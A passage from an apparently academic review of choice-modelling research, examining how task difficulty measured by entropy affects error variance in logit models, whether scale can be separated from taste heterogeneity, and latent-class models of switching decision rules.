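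Danthurebandara and colleagues also tested the effect of designing for the wrong scale function. Using the small format, they built one design for the quadratic function and one for the linear function, and varied the true size of the quadratic effect. When the effect was absent or small, they fitted a linear model to the data from both designs, and the quadratic design lost 16% in accuracy on average. When the effect was large, the linear design lost more, so they recommend always designing for the quadratic function.

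In the second comparison, however, they changed both the design and the fitted model, using a quadratic model for data from the quadratic design and a linear model for data from the linear design. Some of the loss must therefore come from fitting the wrong model, which a researcher could correct after the survey. Both functions also use entropy, so the test doesn't show how the designs would perform if the noise depended on trade-offs that entropy doesn't capture.

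## What estimates of the difficulty effect have found

In 1999, Swait and Adamowicz fitted the entropy model, with its quadratic scale function, to ten data sets to estimate how noise changes with difficulty. A journal version of the study followed in 2001. Four of the data sets record real decisions: yogurt purchases, canoeists' choices of site, São Paulo commuters' choices of transport, and choices of courier. The other six come from paper surveys in North America with 8 to 16 questions each. They used these data because they had access to them and also wanted a mix of private and public goods.

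For each data set they compared an ordinary logit with a model that had two extra coefficients, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, for the effect of entropy on scale. The chi-squared statistic is twice the improvement in log likelihood. A value above 5.99 rejects a constant error variance at the 5% level.

| Data set | Options | Choices | Chi-squared | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Error variance as entropy rises |
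|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt (real) | 3 | 1,641 | 136.6 | −5.222 | 6.761 | falls |
| Canoeing sites (real) | 5 | 1,723 | 4.2 | 5.148 | −4.392 | not significant |
| São Paulo commuting (real) | 7 | 2,826 | 34.7 | −1.377 | 0.756 | rises, then falls |
| Couriers (real) | 9 | 1,670 | 82.6 | −0.806 | 0.612 | rises, then falls |
| Apartments (survey) | 3 | 567 | 14.5 | −1.040 | 1.675 | rises, then falls |
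| Moose hunting sites (survey) | 3 | 832 | 18.8 | −2.056 | 2.903 | falls |
| Orange juice (survey) | 4 | 1,120 | 88.8 | −3.225 | 2.963 | rises, then falls |
| Orange juice bundles (survey) | 4 | 2,909 | 0.5 | −0.237 | 0.161 | not significant |
| Campsites, Atlantic (survey) | 6 | 8,463 | 24.2 | −0.128 | 0.166 | falls |
| Campsites, West (survey) | 6 | 13,955 | 10.3 | −0.112 | 0.123 | falls |

The test rejects a constant variance in eight of the ten data sets. The variance rises and then falls in four of these and falls throughout in the other four. None shows the uninterrupted rise we would expect if close choices confuse people and confusion adds noise.

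Both patterns come from curves of the same shape. In all eight data sets $\theta_1$ is negative and $\theta_2$ is positive, so the fitted variance rises to a peak and then falls. Where it falls throughout the data, the data must start to the right of the peak. This fits Swait and Adamowicz's suggestion that these four data sets may have lacked easy choices. But a quadratic always has a turning point, so a peak outside the data is not evidence that easier choices would have been less noisy.

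### How large the effects are

The coefficients are hard to compare directly because the number of options differs. The next table uses them to show the entropy at which the variance peaks, and how many times smaller than that peak the variance is when all the options are tied.

| Data set | Entropy at the peak | Variance at the peak ÷ variance in an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 0.39 | 960 |
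| Orange juice | 0.54 | 67 |
| Moose hunting sites | 0.35 | 25 |
| Couriers | 0.66 | 18 |
| Apartments | 0.31 | 8.0 |
| São Paulo commuting | 0.91 | 5.1 |
| Campsites, Atlantic | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Campsites, West | 0.46 | 1.6 |

Some of these figures come from extending the curve beyond the data, but the spread is still very wide. A ratio of 1.6 would be a modest correction to an ordinary logit, while 960 is too large to be a believable description of how shoppers get confused. The yogurt coefficients that produce it also predict that a product loses market share when it improves.

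The noise also peaks early, between 22% and 47% of the maximum entropy, so the apartments are not the only case where fairly easy choices are the noisiest.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Adding entropy improved the log likelihood by 5.7% for yogurt but by 0.03% for the western campsites, where nearly 14,000 choices were enough to make a tiny improvement significant. The improvement per choice was about twice as large for the canoeing sites as for the campsites, even after subtracting the 2 chi-squared points expected by chance. But there were only 1,723 canoeing choices, so the improvement was not significant and counts as a failure to find an effect.

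The test also treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble one another. At 16 questions per person, the 1,120 orange juice choices would come from only 70 people. The survey results are therefore probably less certain than their chi-squared statistics imply. The commuters and the courier customers each contributed only one choice, so this problem doesn't affect their results, and the test clearly rejects a constant variance in both data sets.

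### Effort, similarity and narrow ranges

Swait and Adamowicz offer two explanations for a variance that falls throughout. The first is Keller and Staelin's hypothesis that people try harder as choices become more complex. But the later decline in performance that the hypothesis also predicts doesn't appear at high entropies in any of the eight data sets. This is true even of the courier data, with nine options described by nine attributes, and the campsite surveys, with six options described by fifteen. (Where the variance rose first, the model could not have shown a second turn, because a quadratic has only one.)

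If effort matters, incentives might change the pattern. Participants received some kind of incentive in the courier study, the moose hunting survey and both orange juice surveys. Among these four, the variance rises and then falls in two, falls throughout in one and shows no significant effect in one. Among the six without incentives, it rises and then falls in two, falls throughout in three and shows no significant effect in one. This comparison doesn't support the effort explanation, but it is a weak test because the studies differed in many other ways and none measured effort.

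The second explanation, questioned earlier, is that errors are small when the options are close to a tie. The two orange juice surveys give another reason to doubt it. Both had four options and 16 questions, and both gave participants incentives. In the first survey, which had five attributes, the fitted variance drops steeply towards a tie. In the second, which had two, entropies reached 1.359, close to the maximum of 1.386, but the fitted variance changes by no more than 13% over the whole range. If similarity alone made errors small, the variance should have fallen there too.

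Swait and Adamowicz attribute the canoeing result to the narrow range of entropies in those data (1.037 to 1.318), and the estimates fit this explanation well. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that the error variance grows more than 18-fold from the bottom to the top of that range. But if there were no effect, chance would still produce a chi-squared of 4.2 or more about one time in eight, so the data can't distinguish a large effect from none. This is the only data set in which the estimated variance simply rises, and it is also one of the least informative.

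Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that the same explanation fails for the orange juice bundles, because the entropies in that survey started at 0.137 and covered 88% of the possible range. But in their discussion they again suggest that limited data may explain both null results. For the bundles, it seems more natural to conclude that entropy had little or no effect.

### Surveys that varied the workload

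Each of the six surveys kept its number of options fixed, so entropy could vary within a survey only because some sets of options were closer to a tie than others. Swait and Adamowicz chose entropy partly because it also reflects the number of options, but these surveys do not test the effect of that number.

Other researchers have varied features such as the number of options and let the scale depend on them directly. In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied five features of a Chilean survey about travel times and costs: the number of options, attributes, levels and questions, and the range of the levels. All five affected the error variance.

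Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, varied the same five features in a German survey and also found that each affected the variance. Respondents' social and demographic characteristics affected it too.

More demanding choice tasks didn't always produce noisier answers. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010), a British study, Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues gave different respondents surveys of different complexity, and some of the more complex surveys produced a higher scale. The effects were smaller than the researchers had expected, and they concluded that people can cope with large numbers of attributes, options and questions. These findings partly agree with Conlon and colleagues' yogurt experiment, in which people chose more consistently from three or more yogurts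 than from two, but less consistently when there were more attributes.

Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied only the number of options and the number of questions. They concluded that a survey should have six questions with five options each. If five options is the optimum, then extra options don't always make choices noisier, and a linear scale function would miss part of the effect.

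These studies also differ on willingness to pay. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on it, whereas Chung and colleagues found that the numbers of options and questions can change it. Meyerhoff and colleagues instead tested whether the estimates change when the model allows the error variance to depend on the survey's design, and found no significant change. If more options or questions only added noise, willingness to pay should stay the same, because the scale cancels out of the ratio of coefficients. Chung and colleagues' result therefore suggests that something other than noise may have changed in their survey.

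Entropy has remained in use. Bliemer (2024), writing on an online forum, suggested using it to let the scale reflect the complexity of a choice task. Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues used it in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* to explain when people choose to keep things as they are.

Many applied researchers don't examine scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review, covers 28 choice experiments on AI in health care. Researchers looked for differences in preferences in 20 of them but reported analyzing differences in scale in only one.

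### Why the direction differs

Results conflict partly because studies cover different parts of the entropy range. On the orange juice curve, the fitted variance peaks at an entropy of 0.54, where it is 5.8 times its value at zero entropy. It falls to 1.7 times that value at an entropy of 1 and 0.3 times at 1.25. A researcher who asked these people only questions with entropies below 0.5 would conclude that difficulty makes choices noisier, while one who asked them only questions above 1 would conclude the opposite.

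Another reason is that "difficulty" refers to different things. A survey can become harder because the options are closer in utility, because there are more of them, or because they require larger trade-offs, and these may affect noise differently. This may also explain why Swait and Adamowicz's estimates seem to conflict with advice in health economics. Their estimates show error variance falling as choices approach a tie, whereas Jonker and colleagues warn that statistically more efficient designs typically make choice tasks more complex and choices less consistent. Both could be right if efficient designs also make people weigh more attributes against one another, since entropy doesn't measure that extra work.

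Danthurebandara and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the results. They distinguish between the consistency of one person's choices, which they expect to fall as difficulty rises, and consistency across people, which they expect to be lowest at moderate difficulty. The distinction is sensible, but the logit formula is the same for both. If a researcher fits one set of taste weights to everyone's answers, the estimated variance combines each person's inconsistency with the differences between people.

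Differences in taste can produce a falling variance even when nobody finds any choice difficult. Suppose two buses differ only in their fares. Half the commuters give a dollar a weight of −0.1 and the other half −0.9, so the average weight is −0.5. Everyone chooses according to a logit with a scale of 1.

| Fare difference | Entropy at the average weight | Share choosing the cheaper bus | Scale needed to fit that share | Apparent error variance, relative to the true one |
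|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.663 | 61.8% | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| $4 | 0.365 | 78.6% | 0.65 | 2.36 |

A logit that gives every commuter the average weight on price would predict that 88% take the cheaper bus when it costs $4 less. The actual share is lower because half the commuters care little about money, and the model can match that share only by adding noise. The choice with the higher entropy therefore appears less noisy, although the true error variance is the same in both choices.

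Swait and Adamowicz raise this possibility themselves, since they assumed that everyone in a data set has the same tastes. They add that differences in scale can also be mistaken for differences in taste. In work by Swait and Bernardino on three groups of consumers, the groups' tastes looked entirely different until the model allowed for differences in scale, which showed that the groups shared some tastes. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?*, recent studies of how hard options are to compare still fit their models as if a single representative person had made all the choices.

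The people who answer complex questions may also differ from those who answer simple ones. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents decide whether to face three, four or six options at a time. About 30% chose six, and respondents whose earlier answers were least noisy were the most likely to do so. Comparing the groups could therefore make large sets look easier than they are.

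Assigning people to surveys at random doesn't fully solve this problem if some drop out. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to drop out when there were more questions or more attributes, and when each question had five options. If the least attentive people leave first, the remaining answers will be more consistent, and a demanding survey could have a higher scale without helping anyone choose better. This might explain some of the British results, but it would not explain why choices became noisier with more attributes in Conlon and colleagues' experiment.

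Finally, the difficulty of a close choice may make some people concentrate harder and others give up. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, point out that the standard heteroscedastic logit lets the scale change during a survey, but only equally for everyone. If half the respondents became more consistent as entropy rose and the other half less consistent, a model with one pair of coefficients could yield an estimate near zero, and a different mix of respondents could make the estimate positive or negative.

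## What the data can and cannot identify

A larger sample would not settle all of these disagreements, because different accounts of noise can predict exactly the same choices. This is easiest to show for surveys with two options per question.

### Entropy and the shape of the response curve

When Swait and Adamowicz dropped the flat prior, they computed entropy from the taste weights of the model itself. Let $d = V_A - V_B$ be the utility gap between two options. Before any adjustment for difficulty, the logit gives A a probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, so the entropy is

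$$H(d) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q) = \ln\left(1+e^{-|d|}\right)+\frac{|d|}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

The right-hand side contains nothing but the size of the gap. Since the scale depends only on entropy, it also depends only on the gap, and the predicted share is

$$P_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(d)}}, \qquad g(d) = \mu(H(d))\,d$$

Entropy has dropped out, leaving a curve that turns gaps into shares. A random utility model with the same error variance in every task also produces such a curve, namely the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. If $g$ always rises with $d$, some error distribution will reproduce the entropy model's curve exactly. A researcher who had never thought about complexity could therefore fit the choices just as well by giving up the assumption that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. (If $g$ falls somewhere, no such distribution exists, but then the model predicts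 that a bus loses passengers when it improves.)

The argument also works in reverse. Given any symmetric response curve $F(d)$, a logit can match it by using the scale

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{F(d)}{1-F(d)}$$

The table gives this formula's results for two populations in which difficulty has no effect. In the first, the errors follow a normal distribution, with a variance chosen so that the curve matches the logit's slope at a tie. In the second, the errors follow the usual Gumbel distribution, but respondents answer 5% of questions at random.

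| Favourite's share in a logit with scale 1 | Entropy | Scale needed, normal errors | Scale needed, 5% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 1.35 | 0.73 |

Normal errors make hard choices look noisier than easy ones, while random answers make them look less noisy. This is because the model assigns a much lower probability to a careless mistake on an easy question than to one on a close question. Swait and Adamowicz found that error variance fell with entropy in four data sets, and a few inattentive respondents would push the estimates in that direction. Their choice sets had at least three options, so the equivalence is not exact there, but inattentive respondents would still push the estimates the same way.

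The problem isn't limited to entropy. Khan (2013), in *Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions*, uses the equivalence between a two-option logit or probit whose scale can vary freely with the attributes and a model that assumes only that the error has a median of zero, whatever the attributes. Under that assumption the better option always gets more than half of the choices, so the formula above gives a positive scale for every pair, and the logit can match any such pattern of shares.

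The relative taste weights can still be identified, however the noise varies, if the median error is zero. People then split evenly exactly where the two utilities are equal, and those points show how many minutes offset a dollar. Blevins and Khan (2013), in *Distribution-Free Estimation of Heteroskedastic Binary Response Models in Stata*, simulated 2,000 choices with noise that varied strongly with both variables, and estimated a relative weight of 0.29 when the true one was 0.3. Assuming so little makes the estimates less precise. The error of their simplest estimator shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many choices, instead of the usual four.

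### What breaks the equivalence

With three options, entropy depends on the third option as well as the gap between A and B. In an ordinary logit, the odds of A against B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Those odds can change with the third option in the entropy model, but they can also change in a model with independent normal errors, so a shift in the odds is not enough to establish an entropy effect.

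A rise in A's share would be more informative. If the utilities of A and B keep the same distribution when a third bus is added, the addition cannot raise A's share. The entropy model allows it to rise. With Swait and Adamowicz's yogurt coefficients, bus A would get 54% of the passengers against B alone, and 87% once a third bus with the same utility as B is added. Those coefficients are hard to believe, but the calculation suggests collecting choices from the same pair with and without a third option. Even then, decoy effects could raise A's share without any change in the noise.

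Another option is to compute entropy with weights from outside the model. Buses A and B tie exactly under the flat prior, with an entropy of 0.693, while A and D have an entropy of 0.663, although the utility gap is 0.25 for both pairs. Entropy now varies at a given gap, but only because the flat prior is wrong about these commuters. If they did weight the attributes equally, entropy would again depend only on the gap. Weights from a pilot survey have the same drawback, because more accurate weights bring the entropies closer to those from the model's own weights and so help less.

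Measures based on attribute differences are more promising. The ratio of the utility gap to the trade-offs is 1 for A against D and 1/7 for A against B. If nearly everyone chooses A over D but only 57% choose A over B, no single curve relating utility gaps to choice shares can fit both results. Something other than the shape of the error distribution must explain the difference, though it could be a mixture of tastes, as in the snack experiment.

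### Why near ties reveal so little about noise

For two options and a scale of $\mu$, the probability of choosing A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\mu d})$. Its derivative with respect to the scale is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \mu} = d\,p(1-p)$$

At an exact tie $d$ is zero, so the scale has no effect.

The information one answer provides about the scale is $d^2p(1-p)$, the square of this derivative divided by the answer's variance, $p(1-p)$. The next table shows how many answers a researcher would need to estimate a scale of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, even if she already knew the utility gap.

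| Favourite's share | Utility gap | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 56% (bus A against bus B) | 0.25 | 0.015 | 6,500 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.039 | 2,530 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.226 | 440 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.435 | 230 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.209 | 480 |

Fairly easy tasks, in which about 92% of people choose the favourite, are best for measuring noise. In easier tasks, mistakes are too rare to give a good estimate.

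The same thing happens with more options. The derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial \mu} = P_i\Big(V_i - \sum_j P_jV_j\Big)$$

which is zero for every option when all the utilities are equal. The information per answer is the variance of the utilities, weighted by the choice probabilities. In de Palma and colleagues' framework, the benefit of a little more ability to choose is proportional to this same variance. Noise is therefore hardest to measure where it does the least harm.

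Entropy is highest when all the options tie, so the fitted variance at that end of Swait and Adamowicz's curves is always an extrapolation. Close to a tie, the data can reveal a very high scale, because people would reliably pick the slightly better option, but can hardly reveal a very low one. At a utility gap of 0.1, the better option gets 52.5% of choices if the scale is 1 and 50% if people are guessing. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 3,100 answers. Researchers could therefore miss a great deal of confusion in a survey made up of near ties.

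The effect of a taste weight on the share, by contrast, is largest at a tie, because it equals $\mu x_k p(1-p)$, where $x_k$ is the difference between the options on attribute $k$. Close choices help to locate the point where commuters are indifferent between money and time, and easier ones show how reliably they choose when they are not indifferent. This is a good reason to include both, as Swait and Adamowicz advise.

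### Different tastes or different noise

Differences in taste can be mistaken for noise, as in the earlier example of commuters who differed in their fare weights. The reverse can also happen, as it did for the three groups of consumers mentioned there. Swait and Bernardino (2000), in *Distinguishing taste variation from error structure in discrete choice data*, suggest that tastes may be more alike than researchers expect, and recommend also looking for other sources of variation.

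Assuming equal noise across people can also hide differences in taste. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated individual people's risk aversion using a model that adds noise to expected utility. When they gave everyone the same error variance, the estimates fell within a narrow range. When they let the variance differ between people, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models. The size of utility differences depends heavily on a person's risk aversion, so a single error variance can't suit everyone. When they instead measured the options in money before adding the noise, equal and unequal variances gave similar results.

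Comparisons of scale depend on what counts as noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale as differences in how much factors outside the model matter relative to those inside it. A commuter who goes to the nearest stop will therefore have a low scale in a survey about fares and times, even if she is sure of her choice.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives an example in which the kind of taste difference we infer depends on what we assume about error variance. Suppose high earners pay 20 cents to save a minute and everyone else pays 10. Perhaps a dollar counts half as much for high earners, with weights of −0.25 on a dollar and −0.05 on a minute, or a minute counts twice as much, with weights of −0.5 and −0.1. These are different models if the two groups have the same error variance, but the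 data can't separate the two explanations once the variance is allowed to differ between groups.

A model that allows for differences in scale can also make two groups appear to share preferences when they do not. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples, in which respondents in one sample weighed the attributes and those in the other chose at random. They showed that a researcher could wrongly conclude that both groups had the same preferences and differed only in scale, because any set of taste weights predicts nearly random choices when the scale is near zero. Similarly, if people guess when a question is too hard, a model with a low scale for that question will fit well, but this is no evidence that their usual tastes still guide them. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale and the weights multiplied by it, so that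 readers can see when a group's choices barely respond to the attributes.

### Random scale and correlated tastes

The identification problem is worst when scale varies between people for reasons the researcher hasn't measured. Many models represent this with a random scale, which multiplies all of a person's taste weights. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that variation in scale can't be separated from variation in the taste weights themselves.

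Suppose the logarithms of the fare and time weights each have a variance of 1 across commuters and a covariance of 0.4. One explanation is that scale is the same for everyone and people who care more about money also tend to care more about time. Another is that the two tastes are unrelated, with a log variance of 0.6 each, and the logarithm of scale adds a variance of 0.4 to both. The variance of log scale could even be 0.6, with negatively related tastes. All three explanations can give the same distribution of the products $\mu\beta$, which are all that the choices can reveal.

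Hess and Rose illustrated this with data from 2,197 people in Denmark, who made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. The table shows the log likelihoods of their models, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Distribution of taste weights | Constant scale | Random scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
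| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normally distributed weights, adding a random scale improves the fit by 307 points for one extra parameter. With correlated lognormal weights, it adds less than 3 points, and Hess and Rose attribute even that to simulation error. Independent lognormal weights with a random scale fit almost exactly as well as correlated ones without it. The large improvement therefore came from a more flexible distribution, and it doesn't show whether that flexibility represents differences in people's tastes or in how noisily they choose.

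The choice of model still affects practical results. Hess and Rose estimated the value of travel time at 38 kroner an hour when they used one set of taste weights for everyone. The estimate fell to 9 kroner when they added a random scale and kept relative tastes equal.

Hess and Train reach the same conclusion for a wider range of models. They note that researchers can still test whether a model in which scale is the only source of correlation fits as well as one that allows any correlation. If it does, the data are consistent with scale being the only source, but they don't establish that it is, since the sample may be too small to detect other patterns. They cite work by Keane and Wasi on ten data sets, in which simpler patterns of correlation were often good enough but the best one varied across data sets.

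Researchers still use these models. Davis and colleagues acknowledge Hess and Rose's warning about random scale, but maintain that ignoring differences in error variance distorts the estimated weights. They favour models that group people by both taste and scale, and believe that these models separate the two effectively. Boeri, Doherty and colleagues (2011), in *Accommodating for Taste and Variance Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice*, argue that real behaviour probably involves differences in both taste and scale. In their Irish data on walking trails and kayaking trips, the fit, the predictions and the estimated benefits all depended on how they modelled these differences. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity*, warn that choice experiments in health care could mislead if researchers don't formally test for differences in scale.

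These are good reasons to use flexible models, especially for prediction, but they don't answer the objection. A model can predict well with a random scale even if that scale really represents tastes. Hess and Train add that if scale varies within a class of people with supposedly equal tastes, it will absorb any other correlation within the class. According to Hess and Rose, even the researchers who developed the model in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* accept that its advantage could come from a more flexible distribution.

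Hess and Rose exempt models that link scale to something measured, such as the difficulty of a task, and name Swait and Adamowicz's among them. Each person answers both easy and hard questions, so a scale that is fixed for that person can't explain a difference between her easy and hard answers. But Hess and Rose warn that measured scale can still pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out. Entropy is vulnerable to this, as the earlier example of differing fare weights showed.

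### Repeated questions, response times and random assignment

Asking people the same question twice helps to separate disagreement from noise. If person $n$ chooses bus A with probability $p_n$ each time, independently, the expected share of people who change their answer is the average of $2p_n(1-p_n)$. Writing $c$ for this share and $\bar p$ for the overall share of bus A, the variance of the probabilities across people is

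$$\text{Var}(p_n) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \frac{c}{2}$$

Suppose the commuters split evenly between buses A and B. If 50% of them change their answer when asked again, the variance across commuters in the probability of choosing A is zero, and each commuter is equally likely to choose either bus. If only 18% change their answer, the variance is 0.16, which is what we would see if half the commuters had a 90% chance of choosing A and the other half a 10% chance.

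This calculation fails if people remember their first answer or want to appear consistent. It also counts as taste anything that stays the same between the two questions, including a misunderstanding or a shortcut. A higher rate of changed answers in hard tasks doesn't by itself show that difficulty adds noise. At a constant scale, 18% of people would change their answer in a 90/10 task and 48% in a 60/40 task, so the researcher has to allow for that difference.

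Response times can differ between tasks with the same utility gap, and they can vary even at an exact tie, where the choices contain no information about scale. But researchers who use them have to assume that they reflect difficulty or effort. Selection is also a problem. A commuter with a strong preference may answer quickly and consistently because the choice is easy for her, so fast answers can look less noisy even if speed has no effect on noise. Hess and Train raise a related objection to studies that combine measured influences on scale with a random scale, including Börger's study of whether fast answers are more random. They argue that the estimated effect will include any differences in taste that are correlated with the measured variable.

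Random assignment deals with selection better. A researcher could show half the commuters the travel times in minutes and the other half the timetable from the earlier example. Both groups should have the same mix of tastes and are choosing between the same buses, so a difference in shares must come from the presentation, provided that the timetable doesn't make more people drop out of the survey.

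The sample size the researcher needs depends heavily on which buses she uses. If the timetable halves the scale from 1 to 0.5, bus A's share against B falls by only three percentage points, and she needs about 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If she uses two buses that split passengers 90/10 when the times are in minutes, the same halving lowers the more popular bus's share from 90% to 75%, and she needs only about 100 people in each group.

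To turn the change in shares into a change in scale, a researcher also has to know how tastes vary. Suppose 60% of commuters prefer bus A by 0.5 units of utility and 40% prefer bus B by 3 units. If the scale falls from 2 to 1, every commuter's choices become more random, yet A's share moves further from 50%, from 44% to 39%. The added noise leads many of A's supporters to choose B, but few of B's supporters to choose A, because their preference is stronger. From the shares alone, the researcher might think the timetable had made people care more about whatever bus B does well. Giving each person both versions of the timetable, with some questions repeated, would help to rule this out.

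Induced values, as in the phone-plan study, remove differences in taste, but researchers who use them must assume that people handle assigned values much as they handle their own preferences. None of these designs guarantees that a harder question changes only the noise. Commuters who face a timetable, for example, may stop considering travel time altogether, and a researcher has to test whether the relative weights have changed to detect this.

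## Switching to simpler decision rules as tasks get harder

Some commuters might ignore an attribute when faced with a timetable, which is one of many shortcuts that psychologists had described by the 1980s. In the table, a commuter who cares most about the fare applies five of these shortcuts to buses A ($2, 40 minutes, hard seats) and B ($4, 25 minutes, soft seats).

| Rule | What she does | Bus chosen |
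|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an attribute | Leaves out the seats and weighs fare against time | A |
| Most important attribute only (lexicographic) | Takes the cheapest bus | A |
| Counting wins | Notes that B is better on two attributes out of three | B |
| Elimination by aspects | Starts with the fare and rules out anything above $3 | A |
| Cutoffs (satisficing) | Takes the first bus that costs at most $5 and takes at most 45 minutes | Whichever she sees first |

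These rules save work by leaving out information. Someone who counts wins ignores the size of the differences, so she would choose B even if it cost $40.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, explain how people select a rule by a trade-off between effort and accuracy. They measured effort in elementary mental steps, as Conlon and colleagues later did for yogurt choices. For accuracy, they compared the rule's choice with a random one:

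$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{V_{\text{rule}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

where $V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the option with the highest weighted sum.

A simulation study compared ten decision rules on random problems with two to eight options and two to eight attributes. When the attributes had similar weights and some options could dominate others, adding up the unweighted scores was 89% accurate and took about half as many steps as a full weighted sum. When the weights were very unequal, using only the most important attribute was about 90% accurate and took about 40% as many steps as the weighted sum. Shortcuts did especially well under time pressure. With a limit of 50 steps, the accuracy of the weighted sum fell to about 20% in one type of problem, while that of elimination by aspects fell only from 69% to 56%.

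Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in this way. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles, uncovering one payoff or probability at a time with a computer mouse. A 15-second limit cut the number of items they looked at from 35 to 17. It also made them slightly more likely to compare the gambles on one attribute at a time, as elimination by aspects requires. Making the probabilities, which serve as the weights, more unequal increased this tendency much more. Unequal weights change the accuracy of a shortcut but hardly affect the effort it takes, so the students seem to have cared about accuracy as well as effort.

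This account predicts more shortcuts when a question has more options or attributes, because a full comparison then takes more steps. It gives no such reason to expect shortcuts in a near tie, since adding up the utilities of two buses takes the same number of steps whether the gap is 0.25 or 2.5. In the simulations, counting wins performed very poorly once Payne and colleagues removed the dominated options. An adaptive person should therefore use that shortcut less when every option involves a trade-off.

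### A model of switching

In 1996, Swait and Adamowicz let difficulty change the scale while the taste weights stayed fixed. In their 1997 paper, Swait and Adamowicz did the opposite. They assumed that a person answers each question in one of several decision states, each with its own taste weights and a scale of 1. The state depends on a selection factor:

$$Y_r = \alpha_1 H_r + \alpha_2 H_r^2 + \alpha_3 \psi_r + \alpha_4 \psi_r^2 + \alpha_5 H_r \psi_r + \nu_r$$

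Here $H_r$ is the entropy of question $r$ under the flat prior, $\psi_r$ is the cumulative entropy of the earlier questions, and $\nu_r$ is a random error with a logistic distribution. Cutoffs divide the range of $Y$ into states. With three states, a person is in state 1 if $Y$ is below $\tau_1$, in state 2 if it is between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and in state 3 if it is higher. Writing $\bar{Y}_r$ for the factor without its error and $G$ for the cumulative logistic distribution, the probabilities of the states are

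$$W_1 = G(\tau_1-\bar{Y}_r), \quad W_2 = G(\tau_2-\bar{Y}_r)-G(\tau_1-\bar{Y}_r), \quad W_3 = 1-G(\tau_2-\bar{Y}_r)$$

The researcher can't see the states, which makes this a latent class model. An option's predicted share is the average of its logit shares across the states, weighted by $W_s$. The states are ordered, so anything that makes state 1 more likely makes state 3 less likely.

Every state uses a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can approximate simpler rules. If the fare has a very large weight and everything else a small one, the commuter behaves as if she looked only at fares. Swait and Adamowicz therefore inferred the decision rule from the pattern of weights in each state.

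### The orange juice experiment

They applied the model to 3,942 usable answers from a survey of 280 grocery shoppers, each of whom was asked 16 questions about frozen orange juice. The juices differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price. Every question included a sweetened, low-grade juice for $1.00, and some also included the option to buy nothing. Each state had 20 coefficients, because every brand had its own constant and its own weights on the other four attributes.

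Swait and Adamowicz chose the number of states using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log likelihood plus 2 for every parameter. Lower values are better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the sample size, and we can calculate it from their figures.

| States | Parameters | AIC | BIC, sample of 3,942 choices | BIC, sample of 280 people |
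|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7472.8 | 7598 | 7546 |
| 2 | 45 | 7385.4 | 7668 | 7549 |
| 3 | 66 | 7289.6 | 7704 | 7530 |
| 4 | 87 | 7301.8 | 7848 | 7618 |

The AIC and a second reported criterion favour three states. The BIC also favours three if the sample size is the number of people, but only one if it is the number of choices. Counting choices is more consistent with the model, which treats every answer as independent. The evidence for several states is therefore weaker than the AIC suggests.

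They called state 3 compensatory because shoppers in it seemed to use all the attributes. These shoppers strongly disliked the generic brand. In state 1, brand and sweetness dominated. Going from unsweetened to sweetened generic juice lowered utility by 13.2, while a price increase from $1.30 to $1.60 lowered it by only 2.2. No price difference in the survey could make up for added sugar, so shoppers in this state behaved almost as if they had ruled out sweetened juice. In state 2, only four coefficients were significant, one for the package size of Minute Maid and three for the generic brand.

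The next table shows the probability of each state, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Entropy of the question | Cumulative entropy | State 1 (brand and sweetness) | State 2 (a few attributes) | State 3 (compensatory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 39% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 55% | 16% | 28% |
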